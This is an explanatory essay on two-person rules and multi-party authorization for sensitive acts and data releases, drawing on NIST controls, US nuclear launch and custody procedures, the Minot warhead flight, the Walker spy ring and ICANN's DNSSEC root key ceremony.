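# Two-person integrity and multi-party authorization for sensitive data releases

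## What a two-person rule requires and how it can fail

A two-person rule requires two authorized people for a sensitive act. It is meant to prevent any one person from carrying out a dangerous act alone, or at least to ensure that someone else sees it happen. Banks use such rules for vaults, armed forces for nuclear weapons, and technology companies for access to their most sensitive computer systems. The idea goes back to at least 1855, when a British railway was using safes with two locks and two different keys, according to *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a history from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. The name varies by field. The term in US nuclear regulations is "two-person concept", while computer-security standards use both "two-person control" and "dual authorization", which do not always mean the same thing.

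The two-person rule can apply to data as well as to physical assets such as gold. A release is the movement of data from a protected environment to a less protected one. Egress is a broader term for any flow of data out of a protected computing environment, approved or not.

Suppose an engineer who works inside an isolated computing environment wants to send a 200-megabyte file of test results to her office laptop. If she doesn't need anyone else's approval, the system confirms that her account may export files, copies the file and logs the transfer. The same thing happens if she is stealing the file, if an intruder has logged in with her password, or if she has picked the wrong folder by accident. If the system instead holds the file until a colleague approves the transfer, she needs an accomplice or a colleague she can fool to steal it. The intruder needs a second account, and the colleague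 may notice the wrong folder. The strength of this protection depends on what the colleague has to do to approve the transfer.

### Four forms of the rule

Joint presence requires two people to be in the same place for the whole act. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *two-person control* as "continuous surveillance and control of material at all times" by at least two authorized people, each able to detect an incorrect procedure and familiar with the security requirements. The Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept (TPC)* bars any lone individual from unrestricted access to nuclear explosives and other crucial assets. For secret keys and the rooms that hold them, the usual term is two-person integrity (TPI), which means that no one person may hold, reach or be alone with the protected item.

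The threat here is a thief who acts alone and is authorized to be in the room. A second person's presence protects against that thief only if the second person understands what is going on, and definitions differ on whether this is required. NIST defines a *no-lone zone (NLZ)* as an area where, whenever anyone is inside, two or more cleared people must stay within sight of each other. The definition does not require them to be able to recognize a wrong step, so two people could satisfy it while neither understands what the other is typing. This matters a good deal for file exports, where only a file name and a progress bar are visible.

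A split key gives each person part of what the act requires, as with a safe that has two locks or a cryptographic key divided into shares. M-of-N control is the general case, in which any M of N designated holders must act together. A two-of-three arrangement keeps working when one holder is ill or loses a key, but a thief can choose which two to target. Split keys protect against a lone insider and against the theft of any single key or account, but they do not require the holders to understand or even discuss what they are unlocking.

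Approval is the most common form in software, where it is called multi-party authorization. A system carries out a request only after at least one person other than the requester approves it. The AI developer Anthropic has argued for using this form to protect AI models and their weights, the trained numbers that make up a model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) describes a design in which no one has persistent access to production-critical environments. Anyone who needs access must ask a coworker for it, for a limited time and with a business justification.

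Requiring a second person's approval works best against a stolen account. An intruder who has an engineer's password must also get the request past a colleague, who may find it odd and call the engineer to check. Approval is weaker against the engineer herself, because she knows which justifications are plausible and the approver usually does not watch what she does with the access afterwards.

In a recheck, a second person reviews work that the first has finished. Output checkers do this when they review research results for confidential information before the results leave a data enclave. The check is independent if the second person does not know the first person's result, and primed if they do. A recheck is meant to catch honest mistakes, such as choosing the wrong folder or leaving a column of names in a table. It is a poor defence against a thief, who prepares the file with the checker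 in mind. If the first person can send the file before the recheck, the recheck can reveal the loss but not prevent it.

### Four ways the rule fails

The most obvious failure is collusion. Every form of the rule assumes that two people will seldom agree to do together what one of them might do alone. The Missouri Office of Administration's *CC Separation of Duties*, a guideline for state agencies, gives this assumption as the general principle behind such controls. The assumption is plausible, since a thief who looks for a partner risks approaching someone who reports the offer, and experiments can test it. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the catalogue from which US federal agencies select their safeguards, advises organizations to consider rotating dual authorization duties so that two people have less time to arrange to collude.

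A single actor can also get control of both halves without any agreement between the two people. The railway safes of 1855 failed this way. Pedersen recounts that a career criminal, Edward Ager, got a wax impression of one key from a contact inside the South-Eastern Railway Company. He made an impression of the other himself after finding that a railway employee in Folkestone kept it in an unlocked cupboard. He then used the copied keys to open the safes on the train from London. Officials who weighed the boxes at Boulogne found one of them about forty pounds lighter than the London record. This recheck revealed a theft that the split keys had failed to prevent, but it could not show who the thief was. That became known sixteen months later, when Ager confessed.

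Force can defeat a two-person rule just as copying can. In 2004, in Pedersen's account, a gang took hostages from the families of two Northern Bank officials in Belfast. Both men held keys to the vault, and they let the robbers in after closing time. The gang stole £26.5 million. At the Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow in 1983, two guards each knew part of the vault combination. An employee had told the robbers which two, and the robbers poured liquid accelerant over them until they gave in. Keeping the key-holders' identities secret is therefore part of the protection, and a second key-holder adds little once an attacker can threaten both.

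A digital two-person rule can be defeated without violence. An administrator who can create accounts can add one for a fictitious second approver, and an intruder who has taken over two workstations can approve his own request. An attacker can also falsify the screen that both approvers read, in which case both will approve the wrong thing even if each checks it carefully.

A two-person rule can also fail when the second person is real, honest and present but approves the release without examining it. An approver who receives forty requests a day from colleagues she trusts may read only the requester's name before clicking. The log shows two names whether she studied the file for ten minutes or two seconds, so an organization can't judge the quality of its reviews by counting approvals.

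Finally, people bypass the procedure or gradually stop following it. Pedersen quotes an American Bankers' Association committee that investigated safe deposit boxes in 1904. Opening a box was still supposed to require both the customer's key and the company's, but the committee often found attendants "handling both keys, the boxholder at times not even within sight." It attributed this to courteous attendants or lazy customers. The practice is an example of procedural drift, a gradually widening gap between a written procedure and what people do. The key in the Folkestone cupboard looks like another case.

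Some bypasses are official. NIST's catalogue includes an audited override of access controls for situations such as a threat to human life or to an organization's critical missions. NIST also warns organizations to weigh the risk of dual authorization where public safety demands an immediate response. An emergency override is sensible, but a thief with inside knowledge would try it first, so it is tolerable only if its use is audited and somebody reads the record.

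Adding a third approver, the natural response to any of these failures, helps mainly with collusion. It does nothing if all three approvers rely on the same screen and that screen shows false information, and it may make them more likely to approve without properly checking.

### The arithmetic of a second check

Take two people who look for the same error, and let each miss it with probability p. If their misses are unrelated, both miss with probability p². They are seldom quite unrelated. An error that is hard for one person to see tends to be hard for the other, both may have learned from the same faulty instructions, and in a primed check the second person starts from the first one's answer. Let r be the correlation between their misses. Then:

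P(both miss) = p² + r·p(1−p)

The formula follows from the definition of correlation. If each person scores 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch, the covariance of the two scores is P(both miss) − p² and the variance of each is p(1−p). The correlation r is the covariance divided by the variance, so P(both miss) = p² + rp(1−p). This probability is p² when r = 0 and p when r = 1, in which case the second checker catches nothing that the first one misses.

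The figures below are illustrations of the formula. They are not measurements of any real checkers.

| Each person's miss rate (p) | Correlation (r) | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 1% |
| 10% | 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 10% | 1 | 10% |
| 30% | 0 | 9% |
| 30% | 0.5 | 19.5% |

When each checker misses 10% of errors, a correlation of 0.5 between their misses lets through more than five times as many errors as a correlation of zero. The second checker then misses 55% of the errors that the first missed, although she misses only 10% of errors overall, because the first checker has already caught most of the errors she catches.

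The rows at 30% cover a different problem, which is that sharing a task can make each person less careful because each counts on the other. If that raises the individual miss rate from 10% to 30%, two independent checkers together miss 9%, barely better than the 10% that one careful checker would miss alone. With a correlation of 0.5, the pair misses 19.5%, nearly twice as much as the careful individual. A pair loses its whole advantage over that individual once each member's miss rate reaches about 32% if the two are independent, or about 17% if the correlation is 0.5.

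A two-person rule protects less well against theft than against honest mistakes, because a thief who makes a request knows what is wrong with it and wants it to pass. Only the approver might stop it, so the chance that it gets through is the approver's miss rate. That is one in ten for a careful approver and three in ten for one who has come to rely on the requester. Multiplying the two people's miss rates therefore overstates an organization's protection against insiders. Even the approver's usual miss rate understates the risk, since a thief can choose the approver and the time.

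### What NIST's wording leaves to the organization

NIST's catalogue has one control for approval by two people and another for review by a person, and both are templates with blanks for the organization to fill in. The control for dual authorization, AC-3(2), reads "Enforce dual authorization for", followed by a blank for privileged commands or other actions. A data release is therefore covered only if the organization lists it. According to the accompanying discussion, dual authorization mechanisms "require the approval of two authorized individuals to execute." The text does not specify whether the requester may be one of the two or what the approvers must look at before they approve, and it asks organizations only to "consider" rotating the approvers.

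Because AC-3(2) requires only "approval", it is looser than NIST's glossary definition of *dual authorization*, which requires "the presence and actions" of two or more people, each able to recognize a step that is wrong or not allowed. Under AC-3(2), someone could approve with a click from another building. The catalogue adds that dual authorization is "also known as two-person control", which the glossary defines as continuous surveillance by two people. A company that reports having two-person control may therefore mean any of several quite different arrangements, and it is worth asking which.

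AC-4(9) covers human review of information flows. It requires organizations to enforce "the use of human reviews for" flows they define, under conditions they also define. NIST expects automatic filters to handle every case a machine can decide, and human reviewers to replace or supplement the filters in the rest. Filters can test a file's length or type, or search it for particular words. Such rules are poorly suited to images, audio and free text, so the reviewer tends to get the material that is hardest to judge. The control does not set a number of reviewers, so one is enough to satisfy it. It also does not specify what the reviewer should look for, or whether the person who requested the release may choose the reviewer. NIST's published list of changes for its August 2025 update of the catalogue includes neither control.

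Federal agencies do not have to adopt AC-3(2) or AC-4(9) by default. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* sets out starting packages of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, and none of them includes either control. The moderate and high packages include separation of duties, a related control that divides a process among different people so that, for instance, whoever administers access does not also administer the audit. This reduces the risk of "malevolent activity without collusion", according to the control's discussion, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*. But it need not require two people for any single act, so the engineer with the 200-megabyte file could work under separated duties and still export it alone.

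The omission is at least partly deliberate. NIST says that its baselines do not assume that insider threats exist, and that organizations facing such threats will probably need additional controls from the catalogue. NIST's September 2025 draft of enhanced requirements for contractors who hold sensitive federal information repeats the dual-authorization control, including the blank. The final version, Pillitteri and Ross (2026), *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information*, lets each federal agency select the requirements its contractors must meet.

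## Two-person control of nuclear weapons

NIST's controls let each organization decide which acts need two people and what those people must check. The US rules for nuclear weapons are much more detailed, specifying who may serve as one of the two, what each person must know, and when one may lose sight of the other.

The U.S. Air Force sets out its version of two-person control in *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020), amended in April 2022. This instruction replaced the Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), and the stated aim changed slightly. The 2013 aim was that nobody acting alone should be able to mishandle a nuclear weapon or do anything to it without authority. The current aim is to "minimize and detect opportunities" for such acts. The newer wording is more realistic, since a second person can intervene or raise the alarm but can't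 make a wrong act impossible.

### Who counts as the second person

A team consists of at least two people whom a commander has authorized. Under the U.S. Air Force's current instruction, each must hold a reliability certification, be assigned to the task, and have completed training in nuclear surety, the military's term for safety, security and control taken together. Each must also know the task's surety requirements and be able to detect a wrong act promptly. These last two conditions depend on the task, so people qualified to guard a missile may not be qualified to watch someone repair it.

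The Department of Energy's older *Two-Person Concept for Nuclear Explosive Operations* also requires both people to be "in a position to detect" a wrong operation. A technician who understands the work cannot serve as the second person if a partition blocks her view of it.

Reliability screening covers more people than those who handle the weapons. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) applies it to anyone who controls access to the weapons and to anyone with access to sealed authenticators, the codes that crews use to tell whether a launch order is genuine. After the first background investigation, supervisors must keep passing relevant information to the officials who certify people, according to an Air Force manual quoted in *Safe, Secure, and Reliable*, an article in the military safety magazine The Mobility Forum. Screening makes it less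 likely that either member of a pair is a thief or saboteur, and the two-person requirement limits what a thief or saboteur who passes screening can do alone.

No-lone zones for nuclear weapons are also stricter than NIST's definition, which two people could satisfy without understanding each other's work. The U.S. Air Force requires a qualified team. The person who controls entry to the zone can't pair up with someone inside it, and two people who hold only interim certification can't form a team. An unqualified visitor, such as a specialist making one repair, may enter only with two escorts who can recognize a wrong act. Units mark the zones at entry points inside the building but must not post signs outside that would identify the zones.

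Some physical safeguards can replace the two-person team. A unit may store critical components in a vault with two padlocks if no one person can open both and if motion and door detectors report to a continuously staffed location elsewhere. Units may also use numbered or distinctively marked seals, since a broken seal indicates that someone may have had access.

### Violations and emergencies

The U.S. Air Force requires personnel to report a violation whenever a lone individual in a no-lone zone has had a chance to tamper with or damage a weapon or critical component, whether or not they did so. This threshold is sensible because careful tampering may leave no evidence, and waiting for evidence of damage could let a competent saboteur go undetected.

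Under the same test, a momentary breach is not a violation if nobody had an opportunity to do anything wrong. A member of a larger team may use a lavatory inside the zone unwatched, as long as it gives no access to the weapon and the others know where he is and why. Team members may also lose sight of each other briefly when constant observation is unsafe or physically impossible. These allowances require judgement, and a team used to making them could come to excuse too much.

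An emergency suspends the two-person requirement if it poses an immediate threat to people's safety or a weapon's security. Exercises of war plans don't qualify, and units must report each use of the exception. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023), which also apply in wartime, a commander may deviate from specific safety rules in an emergency, but no one may expend a nuclear weapon without a valid, authenticated order.

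The instruction permits another deviation during some maintenance at launch control sites, when one qualified person may watch a door alone. The crew must first remove all critical components from the launch centre and secure the entrance with two combination locks, and no individual may know both combinations. If the person at the door knows one of them, the maintenance team must also fit a numbered seal and confirm its number with someone off site when applying it and again when breaking it. The team gets its seals daily and may not keep spares at the site, since someone could use a spare to replace a broken seal unnoticed.

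### How a Minuteman launch works

Minuteman III missiles stand in underground silos, and crews control them from separate launch centres. The U.S. Air Force requires two certified officers on duty in each centre. One may sleep during a quiet shift, but both must be awake and able to detect an unauthorized act if, for instance, the container of authenticators is unlocked, the blast door is not secured, or a visitor is inside. A few senior commanders may visit while one officer sleeps if they meet certain conditions, including never having seen the Air Force's studies of unauthorized launch.

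When a launch order arrives, both officers must authenticate it before sending either an enable command, which readies the missiles, or a launch command. Former launch officers have described authenticators kept in a steel safe with two padlocks. Each officer knows the combination to only one padlock, so neither can open the safe alone. The officers compare the code in the message with the code in the safe, and a match shows that the order came through the authorized channel.

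Two launch officers who agreed to start a war could not do it just by turning their keys, because they also need codes that they do not ordinarily possess. The Department of Defense's manual describes a system that requires specific coded inputs before an intercontinental missile can launch. Under the missile safety rules, no individual and no courier or installation team may have access to a combination of codes and devices that reveals everything needed for a launch.

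The keys are the best-known part of the procedure. Wellerstein (2018), in *Two-man rule*, describes keys in US silos set too far apart for one person to turn both in the short time allowed, so one officer could not act for both even after incapacitating the other. His source for the distance is an account of the Titan II, an older missile, but Minuteman crews also have to operate separate controls together.

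A second launch centre provides a further check. In normal operation, at least two centres in a squadron must be able to monitor each missile and inhibit its launch. If only one centre sends a launch command, a timer delays the launch for at least 30 minutes, which gives another crew time to notice and cancel it. Because the launch is delayed rather than blocked, a single centre can still launch if an enemy has destroyed the others.

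If only one centre can monitor and inhibit the missiles, the U.S. Air Force normally removes that centre's ability to launch. Its control panel may hold only the code for stopping a launch, and both officers must stay awake. When higher headquarters later allows operational panels into the centre, two full crews must be on duty, and both must authenticate any order.

None of this restricts the president. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), the president is the sole authority for the use of US nuclear weapons. The instruction also counts a nuclear detonation as unauthorized use if the president did not authorize it, so a genuine presidential order can't be unauthorized in this sense, however reckless. The two officers check whether the order is real, but they have no procedure for assessing whether it is wise, and no second person has to approve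 the president's decision. People who cite the nuclear two-person rule as a model for important decisions sometimes miss that it governs the people who carry out the decision, not the person who makes it.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge away from weapons

A second person has to understand the task, but the Department of Defense excludes some people because they know too much. Its directive *DoD Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2013) barred anyone with access to a category of information called Sigma 14 from any two-person team that might have access to a nuclear weapon. The ban took effect six months after the directive was issued in April, and the armed services had to set up a system for tracking the people it covered.

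Sigma 14 is information about how someone might cause a deliberate unauthorized nuclear detonation, including ways to bypass the safeguards. A related category, Sigma 15, covers the design of the use-control systems themselves, which permit authorized use and prevent or delay unauthorized use. The directive doesn't explain the exclusion, but the definition of Sigma 14 suggests a reason. The two-person rule depends on each person being able to recognize when the other does something wrong. Someone who has studied ways to defeat a weapon's safeguards may know steps that look harmless to a partner with ordinary training, so even an attentive partner might provide little protection.

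The December 2024 instruction, which replaced the 2013 directive, still bars people with Sigma 14 access from the teams. The Department of Defense now also requires officials to notify the services when personnel gain Sigma 15 access, but that access alone does not exclude them from the teams. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons and Systems Surety* (2026) implemented the instruction in January 2026.

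The U.S. Air Force also separates knowledge from access in other ways. Its instruction on unauthorized-launch studies restricts the later assignments of people who have seen the studies. Under the missile safety rules, anyone who has had access to current operational code values needs an escort to enter a launch centre or silo that contains operational codes. Someone who has seen a particular silo's computer check number may not enter that silo until the missile's computer has calculated the number and crews have verified it. Otherwise that person might be able to alter the computer's memory and make the later check produce the expected number.

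These exclusions may keep out the people best able to notice an attack on a safeguard, because they understand its weaknesses best. The Department of Defense loses their help on teams but can still use their knowledge to improve the safeguards.

### The flight from Minot to Barksdale

On August 30, 2007, a B-52 bomber carried six nuclear warheads from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana without anyone on board knowing. The Air Force was retiring a type of cruise missile and had planned to fly twelve of them, all with dummy warheads, on two racks of six, but the missiles on one rack still had their nuclear warheads.

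The Air Force's own investigation and a 2008 review by the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, traced the error to the previous morning. Planners had replaced one rack with another because of the age of its components. The movement plan showed the change, but the crew in the storage bunker worked from an outdated paper schedule. Staff had been coordinating the work informally instead of using the official tracking system, which could have shown that the rack wasn't ready.

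Several people should then have caught the mistake. The crew in the bunker was required to verify what each missile carried and began an inspection, but a transport crew arrived early and towed the racks away without making its own check or confirming that the first crew had finished. The munitions control centre was required to confirm the rack's status but cleared it for loading without doing so. The next morning the bomber's radar navigator inspected only the missiles under the right wing, which did have dummy warheads, and signed for all twelve, and the pilot made no final check.

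The bomber had stood overnight at Minot for about 15 hours without the guards that nuclear weapons require. It stood unguarded for about nine more hours at Barksdale, until a crew came to unload it and a crew member noticed something odd about the missiles. By then the warheads had been out of the bunker for about 36 hours, and nobody at Minot had reported them missing.

Teams of airmen handled the missiles at almost every stage, but they thought the missiles were unarmed, so they did not apply the rules for nuclear weapons. A two-person rule depends on an earlier decision about which items need it. If that decision is wrong, the rule may never be applied. The same could happen with a data release if a system labeled a sensitive file as routine and sent it out without requiring a second approval.

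### Exam cheating at Malmstrom

In January 2014 the Air Force announced that missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had cheated on a monthly proficiency exam, and that some had texted the answers to others. It first counted 34 officers who had taken part or had known and said nothing. By the end of the month the count had risen to 92, nearly half of the base's launch officers.

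All of them held reliability certifications. Deborah Lee James, the Secretary of the Air Force, said most had not needed to cheat to pass. They wanted perfect scores because commanders relied heavily on the scores when deciding promotions. The Air Force removed nine officers from leadership posts at the base that March, and the commander of the missile wing resigned.

The cheating shows that screened officers will sometimes collude, but it is weak evidence that they would collude to misuse a nuclear weapon. Sharing exam answers helped a colleague, carried a modest risk and seemed normal to many of those involved, whereas an officer who proposed an unauthorized launch would be asking a colleague to join in mass murder. The silence of those who knew is more worrying, because the two-person concept requires people to report deviations immediately. Dozens of officers failed to report the cheating,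 which was much less awkward to raise than sabotage would be. The Air Force learned of it only because it was investigating some officers for drug offences.

### Whether more checks mean more safety

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding safeguards can make a dangerous system less safe. He compared safeguards to aircraft engines. An extra engine helps if another one stops, but it could also explode and bring down the plane. Past some point, the added danger outweighs the added protection.

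Sagan identified three ways redundancy backfires. A common cause can defeat several safeguards at once. People may shirk because each assumes somebody else will do the work. Organizations may also become overconfident in their safeguards and take larger risks.

Minot fits the first of these well. The crews shared a false belief about what was on the rack, so their seemingly separate checks were highly correlated, with r close to 1 in the formula for correlated checkers. Shirking is also plausible, since the navigator could assume that specialists had already verified the missiles, but there is better evidence of what people skipped than of why they skipped it. The evidence for overconfidence is more indirect. Minot stored armed and unarmed missiles in the same bunker, which is reasonable only if the later checks are reliable. The number of those checks may have made this seem safer than it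 was, but a general decline in attention to nuclear work after the Cold War, which the Defense Science Board emphasized, could also explain the arrangement.

Sagan applied the argument to insiders as well, since every additional guard is another person who might be a thief. A two-person rule reduces this danger but doesn't remove it. Suppose that one authorized person in a thousand would take part in a theft, independently of the others. The chance that a group of 20 includes at least two such people is about 0.02%. For a group of 100 it is about 0.46%, roughly 25 times higher for five times as many people. The missile safety rules address this in a small way by requiring units to keep the number of people in any nuclear operation to the minimum the work requires.

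The strongest reply to Sagan is the rule's long record. Nobody is publicly known to have launched or detonated a US nuclear weapon without authority, and Minuteman missiles have been on alert since 1962. But this record is limited evidence that the rule works. Even if the chance of an unauthorized launch had been 4.6% in each of those 64 years, there would still have been about a 5% chance of seeing none. The record also doesn't show how often anyone tried. If hardly anyone did, screening or the scarcity of people who want to start a nuclear war may explain most of the record.

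Compliance has not always been good. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan reported that officers at Malmstrom worked around the launch safeguards during the Cuban Missile Crisis while hurrying to ready the first Minuteman missiles. One of them later said he could have launched a missile by himself.

Today's launch procedure has an advantage over the checks at Minot because its safeguards depend on different things. A crew that accepts a forged order still has to get past the coded inputs, and a crew that has obtained the codes succeeds only if nobody in another launch centre notices for half an hour. At Minot, one out-of-date sheet of paper misled the crew in the bunker, and nobody after them checked closely enough to catch the mistake until the bomber had reached Louisiana.

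## Shared custody of cryptographic keys

A cryptographic key, unlike a warhead, can be stolen by copying it and leaving the original in its safe, so the owner may not learn of the theft for years. A two-person rule for keys therefore has to prevent anyone from being alone with a key, even for the minute or two it takes to photograph it.

### How John Walker copied the Navy's keys

In October 1967 John Walker, a US Navy warrant officer, photocopied a document while standing watch at the Atlantic Fleet's submarine headquarters in Norfolk, Virginia, and put the copy in his pocket. The next day he drove to Washington, walked into the Soviet embassy and offered to spy for money, according to USNI News' *The Navy's Biggest Betrayal* (2014). His papers included a key list, a sheet with the following month's settings for a Navy encryption machine called the KL-47. The KGB compared the list's format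 with papers from another spy, decided it was genuine and gave him a few thousand dollars.

Designers of encryption machines assume that an enemy may capture one, so they rely on keeping its settings secret. Walker supplied these settings, including a key list for a newer machine, the KW-7, which he delivered in January 1968. Later that month, North Korea seized the spy ship USS *Pueblo* with a KW-7 on board.

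Key lists also suited a spy because they were small, and one list was enough to decrypt a month of messages. Walker estimated that photographing just 20 of the hundreds of messages he saw on each watch would take more than 100 rolls of film over six months, and at first everything he left for the KGB had to fit inside a soda can.

Walker got past the Navy's other controls without much trouble. As an authorized courier, he could carry documents from headquarters to his quarters, where he photographed them with a miniature camera. At a later post in San Diego, he had to take them past several Marine checkpoints. When his security clearance came up for renewal, he forged the paperwork. Years earlier, he had also passed the reliability screening for people with access to nuclear weapons. All of these controls checked whether he was entitled to have the material, and his records showed that he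 was.

In *John Walker and the Fleet Broadcasting System*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2009) drew attention to a thesis by Laura Heath, a US Army major, on why the Navy's system was so defenceless against one sailor, John Walker. Part of her answer was that far too many people had access to the keys, and that the Navy's audits could not have detected copying even in theory. A spy can photograph key lists and leave them all in place for an auditor to count. Former Navy radio operators, commenting on an earlier post by Schneier (2005), complained that Heath had confused two encryption machines, but one added that her point about security still held because Walker had compromised the keys for both.

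Walker later said that he had mostly sold old key lists, which the Navy guarded much less closely, and that the KGB had advised him to avoid future ones. USNI News doubts that many commentators accept his account. Even if it is true, old keys were valuable to anyone who had recorded the messages encrypted with them.

### The rules before and after his arrest

The FBI arrested Walker in May 1985, and in June the Secretary of Defense set up the DoD Security Review Commission in response to the arrests. Its report, *Keeping the Nation's Secrets* (1985), is the best official evidence of what the rules had been. The commission found that the Department of Defense had no overall policy on access to areas containing sensitive information. It recommended a general policy against working alone where Top Secret material was in use or in storage, which individual services could waive. This recommendation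 strongly suggests that no such policy already existed. Individual units or particular types of key may still have had their own two-person requirements, as nuclear weapons did.

Until 1975 the department gave special designations to people with access to cryptographic material and had them sign a statement acknowledging their responsibilities. It dropped the scheme because it covered hundreds of thousands of employees and seemed to achieve little. The commission wanted a narrower version, under which people with extensive access would also agree to take a polygraph test if asked. Walker's case gives little reason to think signed statements work, since he spied for about eight years while the old scheme was in force.

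The Navy first responded by reducing the number of people with access to classified material and beginning random briefcase checks, as The Christian Science Monitor's *US assesses and reacts to Soviet spy damage* reported in June 1985. Schneier (2013) recalled in *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins* that the Navy later introduced two-person control of keys. He was writing when the National Security Agency (NSA) adopted a similar rule for its system administrators, and he cites no Navy document. A self-described retired Navy cryptologist also remembered the change in a comment on the 2005 post. Their accounts agree, but neither gives the new rule's date or wording.

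### How two-person integrity protects a key

The U.S. Air Force's *Communications Security (COMSEC) User Requirements* (1997) contains a detailed version of the rule, though it was issued twelve years after Walker's arrest and by a different service from his. It applies two-person integrity (TPI) to Top Secret keys and to the equipment that generates them. At least two authorized people must be present whenever anyone handles, stores, issues, moves or destroys such a key, and both must understand the task, as the rule for nuclear weapons also requires.

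The key is stored behind two combination locks, and no one person can open both. The unit must list in writing who has access to each combination. It also keeps a central record of all combinations in a secure container, each in its own package, so that it can reach the keys in an emergency. However, anyone who can open these packages undetected can open both locks without a partner.

A no-lone zone is enough while a key is in a machine. When someone loads a new key, the U.S. Air Force always requires two-person integrity (TPI). Under TPI, both people must handle and safeguard the key directly, rather than just be in the same area.

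The same instruction covers old keys like those Walker said he sold. Users must normally destroy a key within 12 hours of its replacement. One person destroys it while a second watches, and both sign the record only after checking the machine and the area around it. Units also normally receive no more than a month's supply in advance, which limits what a thief can take in one visit.

Two-person integrity has several exceptions. Units operating under field conditions don't have to follow it. One person may carry a Top Secret key alone if it is still in the NSA's protective packaging, but a second person must inspect the package for tampering when it arrives. This exception covers the courier's journey that Walker abused. The packaging would reveal a theft only after the thief had seen the key.

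### Whether the rule would have stopped Walker

TPI would have seriously hindered Walker in 1967, when he needed only a photocopier and a moment alone. He would have had to recruit the colleague handling the key with him, or distract that colleague long enough to copy it. He could not have taken a key to his quarters for an evening.

Two-person integrity (TPI) would not have protected most of the other material John Walker sold, which included war plans, operational orders and technical manuals. His son Michael, a clerk on the aircraft carrier *Nimitz*, copied more than 1,500 documents. The U.S. Air Force's TPI rule covers only Top Secret keys and the equipment that makes them. The commission's proposal against working alone was broader, but it was also limited to Top Secret and other specially restricted material.

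Recruitment is a harder test of shared custody, and Walker recruited three people. The most valuable was Jerry Whitworth, a friend and fellow radioman who was active by 1975. CIA's *Ultra and the Walker Case* describes Walker and Whitworth as the ring's key members, both with access to cryptographic material. Walker's brother Arthur, who worked for a defence contractor, supplied repair records and damage-control manuals. Michael joined in 1983.

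None of these recruits could have opened a two-lock safe with another member of the ring. Whitworth served on the supply ship *Niagara Falls* in a post Walker had once held, so they had access to the same keys in different years. By the time Michael joined, Walker had been out of the Navy for seven years. Under TPI, Whitworth would have needed the cooperation of whichever shipmate held the other combination. Walker recruited people he already knew well and could not have counted on finding a friend or relative in that job.

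The ring lasted 18 years, so a patient spy might still have managed to move two members into the same unit. Whitworth had left the Navy, then re-enlisted in 1974 and volunteered for a particular posting. Walker tried to recruit his daughter Laura while she was in the Army, and was still interested years later in her rejoining the military. TPI would have made the spying much more difficult, and more people would have known about the plot.

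Walker's relatives were slow to report him. His wife, Barbara, found classified documents within a year of his first sale, and he took her along to a place where he left material for the KGB. She told the FBI in November 1984, about sixteen years later and long after their divorce. His daughter Laura refused to join in 1979 but did not report him until she had persuaded her mother to come forward. The agent who interviewed Barbara noted that she had been drinking and recommended no follow-up. The case might have ended there if a supervisor had not reread the file during a routine check a month later. A colleague whom Walker tried to recruit at work would have had less reason to protect him. Even so, his history weakens the assumption that a thief who looks for partners will soon be caught.

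The KGB understood the danger better than Walker did. It had warned him from the start to tell his family nothing, and in 1977 his Soviet contact criticized him for recruiting Whitworth. In May 1984, six months before Barbara spoke to the FBI, Whitworth began sending it anonymous letters offering to reveal secrets.

Shared custody also burdened honest sailors. The retired cryptologist who commented on Schneier's post recalled that units divided everyone into two groups, one with the combination to an outer lock and the other with the combination to an inner one. Someone from each group had to be available at all times, which he called a scheduling nightmare. The division does limit who can collude to open the safe. Ten people form 45 possible pairs, but with five people in each group, only 25 of those pairs have both combinations.

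### The key at the top of the internet's naming system

The domain name system (DNS) translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses. Someone who forges its answers can send people to a false website. A set of extensions called DNSSEC guards against this with digital signatures. Each level of the DNS authenticates the keys of the level below, in a chain that starts at the root key signing key. Computers that check the signatures store the public half of this key. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), the nonprofit that coordinates the naming system, holds the private half.

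ICANN keeps the private key in hardware security modules, devices that sign data internally and erase their keys if someone tampers with them. The modules are in two guarded facilities, in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California. Verisign uses a separate key for the everyday signing of the root zone, the list at the top of the naming system. ICANN uses the root key mainly to sign Verisign's keys for the coming quarter, so it normally needs the root key only four times a year.

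Each signing takes place in a public ceremony. An ICANN employee called the ceremony administrator carries out most of the steps, and an internal witness keeps the record. Two safe controllers each know the combination to one safe. The crypto officers are volunteers from the internet community who do not work for ICANN or Verisign. Each facility has seven, and at least three must take part. ICANN designed the procedure in 2010 and has changed some details along with its equipment, but with smart cards it runs as follows:

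1. The participants sign in. The internal witness follows a printed script and writes down the time at which they complete each step.
2. One controller opens the credentials safe, hiding the dial from the cameras. Inside are deposit boxes with two locks each. The administrator turns one key and a crypto officer turns the other.
3. Each officer takes out smart cards in a tamper-evident bag and reads out its serial number. The others compare the number with the record of the previous ceremony.
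4. The second controller opens the equipment safe. The administrator removes a hardware security module and a laptop with no hard disk or battery, and the group checks those bags too.
5. The administrator starts the laptop from a read-only disc, without any connection to the internet, and uses cards from three of the officers to activate the module.
6. The administrator loads Verisign's request. The laptop displays its fingerprint, a short code computed from the whole file, as a series of words. Someone from Verisign reads out the fingerprint that Verisign computed separately, and the participants check that the two match.
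7. The administrator tells the module to sign. The participants then seal the equipment and cards in new bags, record the new numbers and return everything to the safes.

ICANN streams the ceremony, admits outside witnesses and publishes the script, the logs and the recording. Anyone can check afterwards that the resulting signatures cover the right keys.

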